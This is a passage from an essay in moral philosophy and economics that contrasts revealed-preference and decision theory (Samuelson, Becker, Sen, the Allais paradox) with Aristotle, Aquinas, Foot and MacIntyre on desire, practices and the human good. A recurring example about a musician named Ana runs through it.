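The reply also depends on what preferences are. On the behavioural reading, which Samuelson proposed in 1938, preferences are patterns in what people choose. He wanted to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac). His proposal grew into revealed-preference theory.

Suppose concert tickets and restaurant meals both cost $20, and Ana spends $100 on four concerts and one meal. She could have had one concert and four meals for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the first combination. The next month a ticket costs $10 and a meal $30, and she spends $130 on one concert and four meals. The first combination would now have cost her only $70, so she has revealed the opposite preference. No single ranking explains both purchases. When a consumer's purchases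 contain no such conflicts, economists can work out her ranking, and predict how she will respond to new prices, without asking what goes on in her mind.

On the mental reading, preferences are attitudes that help cause and explain choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this view against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" in which a theory means nothing beyond what it implies about choices. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Economists could likewise study choices to learn about preferences, and they could also use what people say as evidence.

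The dispute is still open. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists need some facts about the mind to describe the options a person is choosing between, but argues that preferences themselves can remain behavioural. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) answers the complaint that explaining choices by preferences is circular if preferences are only choices. It argues that an explanation can succeed by bringing many different choices under one pattern, without identifying a cause. Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) argues that the recent defences fail.

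The behavioural reading may well be enough for predicting demand. It is much less suited to a theory of rational choice, because advice requires that people can act against their preferences. When Ana's friends tell her that she is about to do so, they may be right. But if her preferences are whatever her choices reveal, her friends cannot be right about any single choice, and can at most point out that it doesn't fit her others. Morris and Ripstein describe the same tension between explaining behaviour, where we assume that people are rational and infer their preferences from their choices, and advising people, where we take their preferences as given and ask whether their choices serve them. The neutral reply to the Aristotelian also needs the mental reading, since only an attitude, not a pattern of choices alone, could record Ana's judgement about what is good.

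### Becker on the family

Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, applied the model of the rational chooser far outside markets. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he called the economic approach "a method of analysis, not an assumption about particular motivations". He assumed that people maximise their welfare as they conceive it, whether they are selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful or masochistic, and that they look ahead and act consistently over time.

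Becker assumed that people marry when they expect to be better off than if they stayed single, and divorce when they expect that to improve their lives. He said that people who are not intellectuals are often surprised to hear that this is controversial. Combined with assumptions about income, time and the alternatives people have, it leads to less obvious conclusions. Becker predicted that rich couples would divorce less than poor ones because they gain more by staying together, and studies in many countries support this prediction. He also explained why birth rates fell as countries grew richer, although Thomas Malthus had expected higher incomes to raise them. As people's time becomes more valuable, so does the time they spend on children, and parents also spend more on each child's education.

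Gary Becker's "Rotten Kid Theorem" concerns a selfish child with a generous parent. Suppose the parent has $100 and the child $20, and the parent always makes gifts that leave them with equal amounts. The parent gives $40, and each ends up with $60. Now suppose the child could gain $10 in a way that would cost the parent $30. If he did, the family would have only $100 in total, the parent's gift would shrink to $20, and the child would end up with $50. He is better off passing up the $10, so under the right conditions a selfish child acts just as a loving child would.

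Becker also asked how parents shape what their children want. Parents who expect to need support in old age may try to instil guilt, duty and love in their children, because a child cannot sign an enforceable contract to support them later. Becker inferred that state pensions weaken this incentive and so encourage families to drift apart emotionally.

Becker's work shows that the model can include motives besides greed and can generate claims that evidence might refute. The evidence about divorce, however, mainly tests his further assumptions about who gains from marriage. If rich couples had divorced more often, he could have kept the maximising assumption and revised his account of what they want or what their alternatives are. The theorem about the selfish child also shows what an Aristotelian would find lacking in this approach. The loving child and the calculating one behave alike, but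 only the loving child has learned to care about his parent. Becker's model can represent this as a difference in preferences, but it gives no reason to think one set of preferences better than the other.

### Sen's rational fools

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the model from within economics. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, begins with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the "first principle of Economics" is that self-interest alone moves every agent, though he thought real people were at most impure egoists. Sen argues that later economists preserved the principle by changing the definitions. They say that a person who chooses one thing over another reveals a preference for the first, and they define her utility as a number that represents this preference. As long as her choices are consistent, she maximises her own utility whether she is an egoist, an altruist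 or a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this "definitional egoism".

Sen argues against it by distinguishing two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's situation affects one's own welfare, as when, in Sen's example, learning that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick. In commitment, a person acts for a reason other than her own welfare, and may knowingly choose what leaves her worse off. Your concern about the torture is commitment if knowing of it makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

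In the earlier case, Ana turns down the office job for the sake of the other three players. If she does so because the thought of their disappointment would make her miserable, she acts from sympathy, and a pill that made her forget them would remove her reason to stay. She acts from commitment if she stays because the others turned down work when she promised to play the season, even though she knows she would be happier at the insurance company and would soon stop thinking about the quartet. The pill would make no difference to that reason. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's motivating reason, not in how much welfare the person expects. So Ana could act from commitment even if staying were also best for her.

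Promises are a further problem for the standard theory. Morris and Ripstein point out that it evaluates actions by their expected consequences, so a past promise is not in itself a reason to do anything. If keeping the promise has the best consequences, the promise is redundant, and if it doesn't, keeping it is irrational. Yet people who cannot bind themselves often do worse by their own standards. Morris and Ripstein imagine parents who each buy a larger car to protect their children from other parents' large cars. Every parent would prefer that they all drive small cars, but each does better with a large one whatever the others do.

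The philosopher David Gauthier replied that rational people choose dispositions as well as actions. People satisfy their own preferences better if they are disposed to keep fair agreements with others who keep theirs, provided they can all tell who is trustworthy. This gives Ana a reason, based on her own preferences, to be reliable. It does not cover everything Sen means by commitment, because a committed person may keep her word even when a reputation for reliability is worth nothing to her.

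A defender can answer Sen more simply by treating commitment as one more preference. If we describe the outcomes partly by whether Ana keeps her promise, she prefers the one in which she keeps it, and a utility function fits her choice. But then, as in the earlier argument about self-sacrifice, she may choose something other than what is best for her, so the function's numbers no longer measure her welfare. The theorem still holds, but this is a serious problem for economists who use choices to measure welfare.

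### Does the model exclude anything?

Stretching the notion of preference also raises the worry that the model is empty. If a theorist can always find a preference to match what someone does, then "people do what they most prefer" is true however people behave, and so is uninformative about their behaviour. If the theorist instead specifies in advance what preferences are like, for instance that they are self-interested or stable over time, the claim has content but is sometimes false. Sen thought economists had never settled which kind of claim they were making. He suggested that a poll would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who thought it "patently false".

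The defender can say that consistency alone excludes a good deal. Sen accepts this in principle but doubts that ordinary behaviour can test it. Ana's two months of concerts and meals conflict on paper, but after four concerts she may simply have wanted a change, or her tastes may have shifted. Clearer evidence comes from choices between gambles that a person can consider at one sitting. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

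| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 1, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, since they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

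No utilities for the three sums of money can produce both preferences. Let the utility of $0 be 0. Preferring Gamble 2 to Gamble 1 then requires

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400),

and so 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). But preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 requires 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400), which is the exact opposite. The culprit is independence. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever gamble one chooses, so by that axiom they should make no difference. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical.

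The model therefore has content, because it excludes some preferences, but many people have those preferences, so it is false as a description of them. It may still be a standard that they ought to meet, but plenty of people see nothing irrational in the Allais preferences even after someone explains the conflict. Some decision theorists agree, including Lara Buchak, who has replaced Savage's counterpart of independence with a weaker axiom that allows people to give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. A theorist who wants to keep the standard model as a description can attribute the deviations to random error, as machine learning researchers often do when they model human choice, but the Allais preferences are too systematic for that to be convincing.

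We can also save the axioms by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who wins nothing in Gamble 1 has thrown away a certain $2,400 and would bitterly regret it. If we describe that outcome as "$0 and regret" instead of "$0", it differs from winning nothing in Gamble 3, and the contradiction disappears. This is quite plausible as an account of what people care about, but if we accept every such redescription, no pattern of choice can violate the axioms. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can say that tea when coffee was available differs from tea when juice was available.

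The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two responses. One is to accept that the theory sets no standard anyone could fail to meet, and to use it only to organise what we know about people's beliefs and desires. The neutral reply to the Aristotelian is then entirely safe, but the claim that rationality consists in maximising expected utility can no longer guide anyone's choices.

The other response is to limit the redescriptions. A theorist might allow only those that give a simple overall account of a person's choices, which makes the theory testable but doesn't show that a person with complicated preferences is irrational. Or the theorist might allow a redescription only if it picks out a difference that someone could reasonably care about. Regret over a lost $2,400 would probably qualify, but the mere fact that juice was also on the menu probably would not. This second restriction restores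 the axioms as a standard of rationality, but to apply them the theorist has to judge which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. The Aristotelian says that a theory of rational choice needs judgements of that kind.

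## Aristotle and Aquinas on desire and the human good

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle works out what is worth caring about by starting from what people do things for. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship and strategy at victory. Some aims serve others. A bridle-maker works for the sake of riding, and cavalrymen ride for the sake of the general's victory. Aristotle ranks an aim above those that serve it because people pursue them for its sake.

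Ana practises scales so that she can play in tune, and she wants to play in tune so that the quartet can play Beethoven well. She may want that for the sake of something else, but Aristotle argues that the series must stop somewhere, because if we chose everything for the sake of something further, our desire would be "empty and vain". If there is one thing that we want only for itself, and we want everything else for its sake, it is the chief good, which philosophers call the final end.

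Even if every chain of desires ends in something wanted for its own sake, it doesn't follow that they all end in the same thing. Someone might want both music and her sister's welfare for their own sakes. Aristotle allows for this, since he begins with an "if" and later says that if there are several final ends, we should look for the most final. People want wealth and flutes only for their use. They would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, but they also choose them because they think these will bring happiness, which nobody chooses as a means to anything else.

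"Happiness" here translates *eudaimonia*, which means flourishing rather than a mood. Aristotle adds that a happy life lacks nothing, so happiness cannot be one good among others. If it were, adding even the smallest good to it would make it better.

A preference theorist could accept nearly all of this and say that Ana's final end is the whole life she most prefers. Aristotle himself remarks that people agree on little more than the word "happiness", and that the same man identifies it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor.

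### The function argument

Aristotle gives the word some content by asking what the characteristic work, or function, of a human being is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A flute-player's good, as a flute-player, is to play well.
2. Human beings have a function, as carpenters and tanners do, and as eyes, hands and feet do.
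3. This function must be peculiar to human life. It cannot be growth, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share.
4. What remains is an active life guided by reason. This includes thinking, and also the desires and feelings that can respond to thinking.
5. To perform any function well is to perform it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

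The second premise is poorly supported. A carpenter has a function because other people want houses, and an eye has one because of what it does for the body. A human being is neither a trade nor an organ, so these examples don't show that humans have a function. The third premise has a different problem. Cooking and forging banknotes are also unique to humans, so uniqueness alone can't identify the human good.

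The argument is more convincing if reason matters because of its effect on everything else we do. Horses and people both eat, but a person decides what to eat, when and with whom, and can decide badly. A creature that lives by its judgements and by desires that respond to them will live well only if it judges and desires well. This is plausible, but it leaves open which judgements are good. Aristotle fills in the outline with particular virtues, such as courage, temperance and justice. He admits that he is addressing people already brought up in good habits, and he does not expect to persuade anyone else.

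The fourth premise matters most for the dispute about preferences. Aristotle thinks the desiring part of us can listen to reason as one listens to a father, and his evidence is that we give people advice and reproof. We don't reprove friends for slow digestion, but we do tell them they are too fond of revenge, and sometimes they change.

### Real and apparent goods

Aristotle calls the desire for an end "wish", and he asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. The first answer implies that people who choose something bad do not wish for what they choose, and the second implies that nothing is by nature worth wishing for. Aristotle concludes that the proper object of wish is the good, but that people wish for what seems good to them. He compares this to health. What is wholesome for a healthy body may differ from what suits a sick one, and a sick person's sense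 of sweet and bitter is unreliable. A good person judges correctly what is good in each case, as a healthy person does with tastes. Most people's mistakes come from pleasure, which seems good even when it isn't.

Pleasure is a poor guide to the good partly because there are as many kinds of pleasure as there are kinds of activity, as Aristotle argues in Book 10, *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*. People who enjoy geometry become better at it, but flute-lovers who overhear a flute can no longer follow a discussion, and theatre audiences eat the most sweets when the acting is bad. If pleasure were a single thing that activities supplied in different amounts, the flute should make the discussion more enjoyable. These examples are not decisive, because a hedonist could reply that the flute merely takes up the listener's attention. Aristotle also claims that a pleasure is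 good if the activity is good and bad if the activity is bad. On this view, the enjoyment that Parfit's imagined sadist gets from causing pain does not count in favour of his life.

Aristotle holds that the measure in such cases is what appears good to a good person. Harsanyi also relied on an improved judge, but for him a person's fully informed preferences determine what is good for her, while Aristotle's good person recognises something that was already good. Aristotle's account risks circularity, because although we can tell that a patient has a fever without asking whether honey tastes bitter to him, it is harder to tell who has good judgement without first deciding what is good. The function argument gives some independent guidance about what is good, though only in outline.

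### Learning what to want

Aristotle thinks that people acquire good judgement of this kind by practice. They are not born with it, but their nature allows them to develop it. A stone cannot learn to rise, even if someone throws it upwards ten thousand times, but people learn to play the lyre by playing it. They can also learn to play it badly, which is why they need teachers. In the same way, people become just by doing just things and brave by standing their ground in danger.

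Aristotle argues that a person can do just things before becoming just. Similarly, a pupil can write a grammatical sentence because someone told him what to write, and only later write one from his own knowledge of grammar. A just person knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. A beginner may do the same act without meeting any of these conditions.

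The beginner's feelings show how far she is from virtue. If two people refuse another drink, one gladly and the other resentfully, Aristotle would call only the first temperate. An economist who looks only at their choices would find no difference between them, as with Becker's loving and calculating children. Aristotle agrees with Plato that the right education teaches people to enjoy and dislike the right things.

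For Aristotle, training one's desires improves the premises one reasons from, although he also says that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not ask whether to heal, only how. This sounds like decision theory, which takes people's preferences as given. But Aristotle distinguishes cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has, from practical wisdom, the acquired ability to judge well what is good to do in particular circumstances. Practical wisdom requires a good target, and a person's character determines what her targets are. A swindler may choose his means perfectly, but on Aristotle's view he reasons badly because he starts from a false idea of what is worth having.

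A sceptic may say that habituation is only conditioning, and that a community could train children to enjoy cruelty by the same methods. Aristotle's own remarks give the sceptic some support. He thinks argument rarely changes anyone's character unless good habits have prepared the person for it, as a farmer prepares soil for seed, and he praises Sparta for regulating its citizens' upbringing. So habituation explains how people could come to see what is good, but it doesn't show that what they have learned to admire is good.

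If character determines what seems good to us, perhaps we are not responsible for pursuing the wrong things. Aristotle replies that we are partly responsible for our characters because we formed them by our actions, although an unjust man cannot become just merely by wishing it, any more than he can call back a stone he has thrown. This is a fair answer about habits formed in adulthood, but it is less convincing about those formed in childhood, which Aristotle thinks make "all the difference".

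### Aquinas on the will

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas built these remarks about wish into a theory of the will. In *The Objects of the Will*, a section (or "question") of his *Summa Theologiae*, he defines the will as a rational appetite. An appetite, for him, is a thing's inclination towards whatever suits it. A stone is inclined to fall without being aware of anything, and a dog is inclined towards food that it perceives. Human beings also have a general idea of goodness, and the will is the inclination that follows from thinking of something as good.

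A person can will something only if it appears good to her, whether or not it is good. Philosophers now call this thesis the guise of the good. Orsi (2026), in *Sub Specie Boni, Sub Ratione Boni*, found 69 places where Aquinas speaks of willing or desiring something under the "aspect" of good. Aquinas uses a similar phrase for the mere semblance of good only six times, nearly always about people who mistake something bad for good. One of them is a man who knows that fornication is bad in general but judges that this act would be good for him now. Orsi also points out that, for Aquinas, the will responds to a good only if that good seems suitable for the person herself. This resembles Railton's resonance requirement. William of Ockham rejected the guise of the good in the fourteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about it.

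Aquinas comes close to a preference-satisfaction account in *The Attainment of Beatitude*, "beatitude" being his term for happiness. He writes that to desire happiness is simply to desire that one's will be satisfied. An old definition says that the happy person has everything he desires. Aquinas accepts this if it refers to what people desire by nature, because only a perfect good could satisfy that desire, but rejects it if it refers to whatever people have judged to be good. Getting those things can make a person wretched if they keep him from what he naturally wants, just as a false belief can keep him from learning the truth.

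The reasoning behind this answer takes three steps:

1. A person wants something because she takes it to be good in some way.
2. So getting it gives her what she was after only if it really is good in that way.
3. If it isn't, then her desire is satisfied, but she is no better off for having it.

Aristotle says that people seek honour to assure themselves that they are good, and so they want it from wise people who know them. A vain man with a crowd of flatterers gets plenty of honour but no such assurance.

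A preference theorist can reply that the vain man wanted deserved honour and hasn't received it, so his preference is not satisfied. This reply handles many cases. The two accounts disagree about a man who knows that the praise is flattery, has thought it over, and wants it anyway. According to the preference theorist, the flattery is good for him. Aquinas could allow that the man enjoys it but would deny that it does him any good beyond the enjoyment. Whether Aquinas is right depends on the first step, that wanting involves a judgement that can be false. If wanting is simply being drawn to something, the man has made no mistake.

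### What happiness cannot be

In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas argues that each person has only one final end. A final end would have to leave a person with nothing else to want, so there cannot be two. He considers the objection that, according to Augustine, some philosophers proposed pleasure, tranquillity, natural advantages and virtue as four final ends. Aquinas answers that they meant the four to make up one complete good. This makes his claim easier to accept but much less informative, because any set of aims can form a single end if we may simply list them together. He also thinks that people need not always have the final end in mind, just as a traveller need not think about his destination at every step.

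Aquinas holds that everyone wants such a good but that people disagree about what it is, much as some prefer the sweetness of wine and others that of honey. In *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, he rules out the usual candidates. Wealth cannot be the final end because food and houses exist to support human life, and money exists to buy them. People also tend to despise such goods once they have them and want others, which Aquinas takes as evidence that these goods were never enough. Honour is a sign of some excellence the person already has, and fame may rest on a mistake. Power can serve good or evil, so happiness would more plausibly lie in using it well. Aquinas also rejects life and health because he thinks human life is for something beyond its own preservation, just as a ship's captain does not sail in order to preserve the ship.

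Pleasure is a more serious candidate for the human good, because it seems absurd to ask why anyone wants to be delighted. Aquinas replies that delight is what we feel when our desire comes to rest in something good. It accompanies having the good, as the ability to laugh accompanies being a rational animal, but is not itself the good. People want delight because of the good, not the other way round.

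These arguments are strongest against wealth, which few preference theorists would call good in itself. The arguments about honour and power show that neither could be the whole of happiness, though either might be part of it. The argument about pleasure assumes that something other than the pleasure makes the experience good, which hedonists deny. The common refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine gives this assumption some independent support.

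Aquinas goes beyond Aristotle by arguing that only God could satisfy us completely, because we can think of goodness in general and so no limited good would be enough. For Aquinas, perfect happiness consists in seeing God's essence, which nobody can do in this life or by natural powers alone. Aristotle ranked contemplation above politics and war and called it the activity of something divine in us, but he was looking for a good that people could achieve by their own actions. He also thought that even a good man would not be blessed if he suffered misfortunes like those of Priam, the king who lost Troy and his sons. Aquinas keeps Aristotle's life of virtue as an "imperfect" happiness, which people can reach by their own efforts and can also lose.

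Ruling out wealth, fame and other limited goods is not enough to show that human happiness lies in God. We may always be able to want something better than what we have, even if nothing would satisfy us completely. Aquinas relies on separate arguments that God exists and that human beings are capable of seeing him. Readers who reject those arguments can still accept much of what he says about wealth and fame, and can treat what he calls imperfect happiness as the only kind there is. Accepting the arguments gives a further reason not to measure the good by adding up satisfactions, because Aquinas holds that someone who has the perfect good is no happier for having other goods as well, and that no number of limited goods would amount to it.

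### Natural goodness: Anscombe and Foot

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helped revive this approach in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She thought moral philosophers should stop talking about what people "morally ought" to do, because the phrase made sense only for people who believed in a divine lawgiver. They could instead ask what a human being needs to flourish. She observed that the number of teeth human beings have as a species is not the average number that people actually have. She suggested that human beings might "have" certain virtues in the same sense, even if most individuals lack some of them. Anscombe acknowledged that philosophers did not yet have the account of human nature and flourishing that this would require.

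Her friend Philippa Foot offered part of one in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep, sturdy roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too. In each case we describe how that kind of living thing lives, find out what a feature contributes to that life, and judge the individual accordingly. Foot judged human beings in the same way. People depend on one another's promises, so someone who breaks his word whenever it suits him has a defective will.

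This gives Ana a reason to finish the season with the quartet if she promised to, whatever she now prefers. Kraut finds the same approach in MacIntyre, who compares human beings with wolves, dolphins and gorillas and says they flourish by developing their powers.

### Does biology supply purposes?

Many philosophers object that purposes of this kind have no place in modern biology. According to the theory of natural selection, oaks have deep roots because deep-rooted oaks left more descendants. This explanation does not show that leaving descendants is worthwhile, and selection also favours some ugly traits. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. If a similar tendency turned out to have helped men reproduce, nobody would conclude that men who lacked it were defective.

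Foot replied that she was not using "function" in the evolutionary sense. Calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the history of the species, whereas its function, in her sense, is what it does in the life that members of the species lead now. A vet can tell that a hawk's eyesight is poor without knowing anything about evolution. Foot also denied that the human good is survival and reproduction, and thought a childless life could be good. Human beings act on reasons, so for her a good human life includes recognising good reasons and acting on them.

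This reply removes the conflict with evolutionary theory, but it weakens the comparison with wolves. We can learn what a wolf needs by watching wolves, but when we watch human beings we find both promise-keeping and war, and we have to judge which reasons are good to decide which of the two belongs to the life that is good for us. The appeal to nature is still useful for things people can hardly live well without, such as health, company and being able to trust others, but it gives Ana much less help in choosing between a quartet and an office.

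### Kraut's question

Even if there is such a thing as a good human being, it may not be good for a person to be one. Kraut raises this problem about MacIntyre's claim that teachers achieve their own good by putting their students' good first. If the claim means only that such teachers have done something good, MacIntyre may be saying little more than that they did the right thing. If it means that their own lives go better as a result, he needs to explain how. Kraut then asks more generally, "how is being a good human being good for a human being?"

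In the function argument, Aristotle moves from what a good human being does to what is good for a human being. He assumes that the two go together but does not show that they do. A guard dog that performs its function well may have a worse life than a lazy one.

Aristotle says elsewhere that people who love justice enjoy acting justly, so their lives don't need pleasure added as "a sort of adventitious charm". A teacher who has learned to care about her students does not give up her own good when she spends an evening on their essays, because teaching them well is a large part of what she wants to do with her life. This is a good answer in her case, and a preference theorist would agree with it. The difficulty is the contented swindler, who enjoys his life just as much. Aristotle would say that the swindler's enjoyment is worth little because his activities are bad, but that is the claim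 in dispute.

Virtue can also require people to give up a great deal. Foot discusses the letters of Germans who were about to be executed for opposing the Nazis. They could have saved themselves by going along with the regime. She thought they sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another, because they could not have been happy on those terms. This last point is persuasive about people who already loved justice, but it doesn't show that someone with fewer scruples would have been better off sharing theirs.

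Preference theorists had trouble explaining how Ana could sacrifice her own good by doing what she most preferred, and Aristotelians have a similar problem if acting well is the whole of living well. Aristotle avoids it by admitting that a happy life also needs friends, health, moderate means and some luck, so Ana can lose something real by keeping her promise. But then a person can be good without doing well, and an Aristotelian who tells Ana that keeping her promise will be best for her, all things considered, needs more than the function argument to show it.

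## MacIntyre on practices and the education of desire

Human nature alone gives Ana little help in choosing between Beethoven and insurance claims. MacIntyre thought that people learn to make such choices well in the activities they share with others. He worked out this view in *After Virtue* (1981), where he tried to revive Aristotle's ethics without Aristotle's biology. (He later decided that he needed the biology after all.)

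### The child who plays for candy

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers him 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth whenever he wins, and always plays so that winning is hard but possible. The boy now plays to win. But as long as candy is his only reason to play, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it, because he gets the same candy either way.

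With luck, the boy gradually comes to care about what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and imagination. He then wants to play as well as he can, and cheating stops making sense. If he cheated, he would still get the candy, but he would defeat himself because he would not get what he has come to want.

MacIntyre calls candy, money and prestige external goods, because chess is only one of many ways to get them. People can get the internal goods of chess only by playing it, or a game very like it. They also need examples from the game to say what these goods are, and experience of the game to recognise them. Ana would similarly struggle to tell the insurance company's recruiter what it is like when four players slow down together without a signal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that the more money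 or fame one person has, the less there tends to be for others, whereas a well-played game of chess benefits the loser too, and other players can learn from it.

MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity, such as chess, with its own standards of excellence. People achieve its internal goods by trying to meet those standards, and in doing so they extend both their abilities and their ideas of what is worth aiming at. *Practices and Their Appeal* lists football, physics, farming, music and family life among MacIntyre's examples, and bricklaying and tic-tac-toe among the activities he excludes. He never draws the boundary precisely, but tic-tac-toe falls outside his definition because anyone can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon and then has no further skill to develop.

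To become good at chess, the boy has to let better players judge his moves. He can't become a grandmaster by deciding that he is one, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that announcing it would only put him outside the chess world. As he improves, he can start to argue with his teachers about what counts as good play, and he learns what he was turning down at seven. MacIntyre concludes that people who lack experience of a practice are not competent to judge its internal goods.

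A preference theorist can describe all this without mentioning internal goods. The boy used to prefer candy and now prefers chess, and at each stage getting what he prefers is good for him. Harsanyi might add that the boy's "true" preference was for chess all along, since he would have wanted to play if he had known what it was like. But nobody can give the boy that knowledge and leave his other wants as they were, because he gets it by playing, and playing changes what he wants.

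MacIntyre needs the stronger claim that the boy's change of taste is a kind of learning. Part of it clearly is, because if he can now see that sacrificing a knight wins the game, the sacrifice would also have won before he could see it. But skill at chess doesn't settle whether the game is worth his evenings. A grandmaster can understand chess as well as anyone and still be sick of it. So experience of chess may be necessary for judging what it offers, but people with that experience can still disagree about how much it matters.

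MacIntyre also thinks people need certain virtues to achieve internal goods, above all honesty, justice and courage. A quartet whose members flatter each other will not improve, and neither will one that blames every wrong entry on the newest player. His claim is more convincing about groups than individuals. MacIntyre accepts that a mean and dishonest person can be a great player, though he thinks such people depend on the virtues of the others who keep the practice going.

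### Families, schools and workplaces

A good performance by Ana's quartet is a common good, because the players can achieve and enjoy it only together. Kraut notes that MacIntyre distinguishes common goods from what economists call public goods, such as roads. Many people benefit from a road, but each driver uses it for her own journey. In *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, MacIntyre claims that people can achieve their individual goods only by achieving common goods with their families, fellow workers and fellow citizens.

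Kraut reads MacIntyre as holding that a family flourishes when each of its members achieves the goods specific to family life. This is more modest than the claim, which MacIntyre's view might suggest, that a group has a good of its own for which its members should sacrifice themselves. Preference theorists could accept the modest claim. If Ana wants to play quartets, she needs three other players, and she can't get what she wants unless they are getting something they want too. Preference theorists would be less willing to accept MacIntyre's view that a person depends on others to find out what to want.

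MacIntyre's remarks on schools illustrate the difference. He thinks teachers do badly when they concentrate on skills and ignore what the skills are for, and worse when they concentrate on the skills employers happen to want. In a good school, students develop their powers and "find a direction that they can make their own". Any liberal could agree with that, but in a passage that Kraut quotes, MacIntyre also says that students should acquire "a sense of the ends that should be theirs", and he denies that their good consists in becoming "autonomous preference maximizers". On his view, a school can have failed to educate a student well even if she leaves it knowing exactly what she wants and how to get it.

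MacIntyre says the common good at work lies in producing things that contribute to the life of the community and in becoming excellent at producing them. He praises W. Edwards Deming, an American management theorist who taught Japanese car manufacturers after the Second World War. In MacIntyre's account, most of the workers had followed mindless production-line routines while inspectors checked the results, but after Deming's reforms each team was responsible for a particular car and took it through every stage. This overstates the change, since Toyota gave teams of workers more responsibility for quality but kept its moving assembly lines. MacIntyre's other example is a guild of fishing families at Thorupstrand in Denmark, whose work he describes as part of a way of life they want to keep going, and not just a means of earning money.

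The praise for Deming was a change of mind, or at least of tone. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* points out that *After Virtue* had treated managers' claims to authority and effectiveness as part of a "theatre of illusions". MacIntyre still thought practices were in constant danger from the institutions that house them. Chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals, and these institutions have to raise money and compete for status. Burns (2022) examines the claim in *After Virtue* that this gives institutions a corrupting power. Ana's quartet, for example, needs an agent to find it bookings, and the agent may press the players to drop late Beethoven for film music.

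### How people come to maximise preferences

In *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, MacIntyre uses this account of learning against the view that people simply act to satisfy whatever preferences they have. Philosophers usually trace that view to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who held that reason by itself never moves anyone to act. According to Skidelsky, MacIntyre has no knockdown argument against Hume's followers. He tries instead to explain how they came to hold their view, in roughly these steps:

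1. A desire explains an action only if we can see some good in what the person wants.
2. People therefore have to learn which things are good and how much each one matters, and they learn this with others, in families and practices.
3. Modern markets and institutions teach a different habit, that of satisfying one's own preferences in competition with everyone else.
4. People who have this habit reason much as the preference theory says they do.
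5. So the theory describes one social type, and its defenders have mistaken that type for human beings in general.

Skidelsky illustrates the first step with a diner who waves at a waiter. We understand her at once if she wants more chocolate cake, but if she wants to imitate a poplar swaying in the wind, we are baffled until we learn what she sees in it. A Humean could answer that the second desire is merely unusual, and that a further desire would explain it, such as a dancer's desire to rehearse her part. MacIntyre would say that this explanation helps only because we already know what is good about dancing. The example shows that we look for a point in what people want, but not that the point has to be a real good, since we could understand the diner if she wanted something that people commonly enjoy.

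MacIntyre explains the second step most clearly in a later reprinted essay, *On Having Survived the Academic Moral Philosophy of the 20th Century*. Children have to learn to distinguish what is worth choosing from what they want and from what will please the people they want to please. They learn this first at home and then in practices, and MacIntyre's examples include playing in string quartets. But Ana can't learn from playing in the quartet how much of her life to give to it. MacIntyre thinks she can work that out only with "trusted but critical others", who help her see what she has cared about too much or too little. As she corrects her desires, she forms a clearer idea of a final end. Decision theorists needn't deny any of this, since they leave open how people arrive at their rankings.

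For the third step, McMylor (2019), in *MacIntyre's Critique of the Performative Legitimation of Capitalist Modernity*, quotes a passage in which MacIntyre says that success in modern societies means getting one's own preferences satisfied "rather than those of others". People learn to treat each other as rivals for this success in markets, politics, and even private life. MacIntyre thinks this harms the winners as well, because nobody has taught them how to choose. His claim is partly empirical, though he supports it more with history and examples than with measurements. Researchers have run experiments on how institutions change what people want.

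### The painters' workshop and the advertising agency

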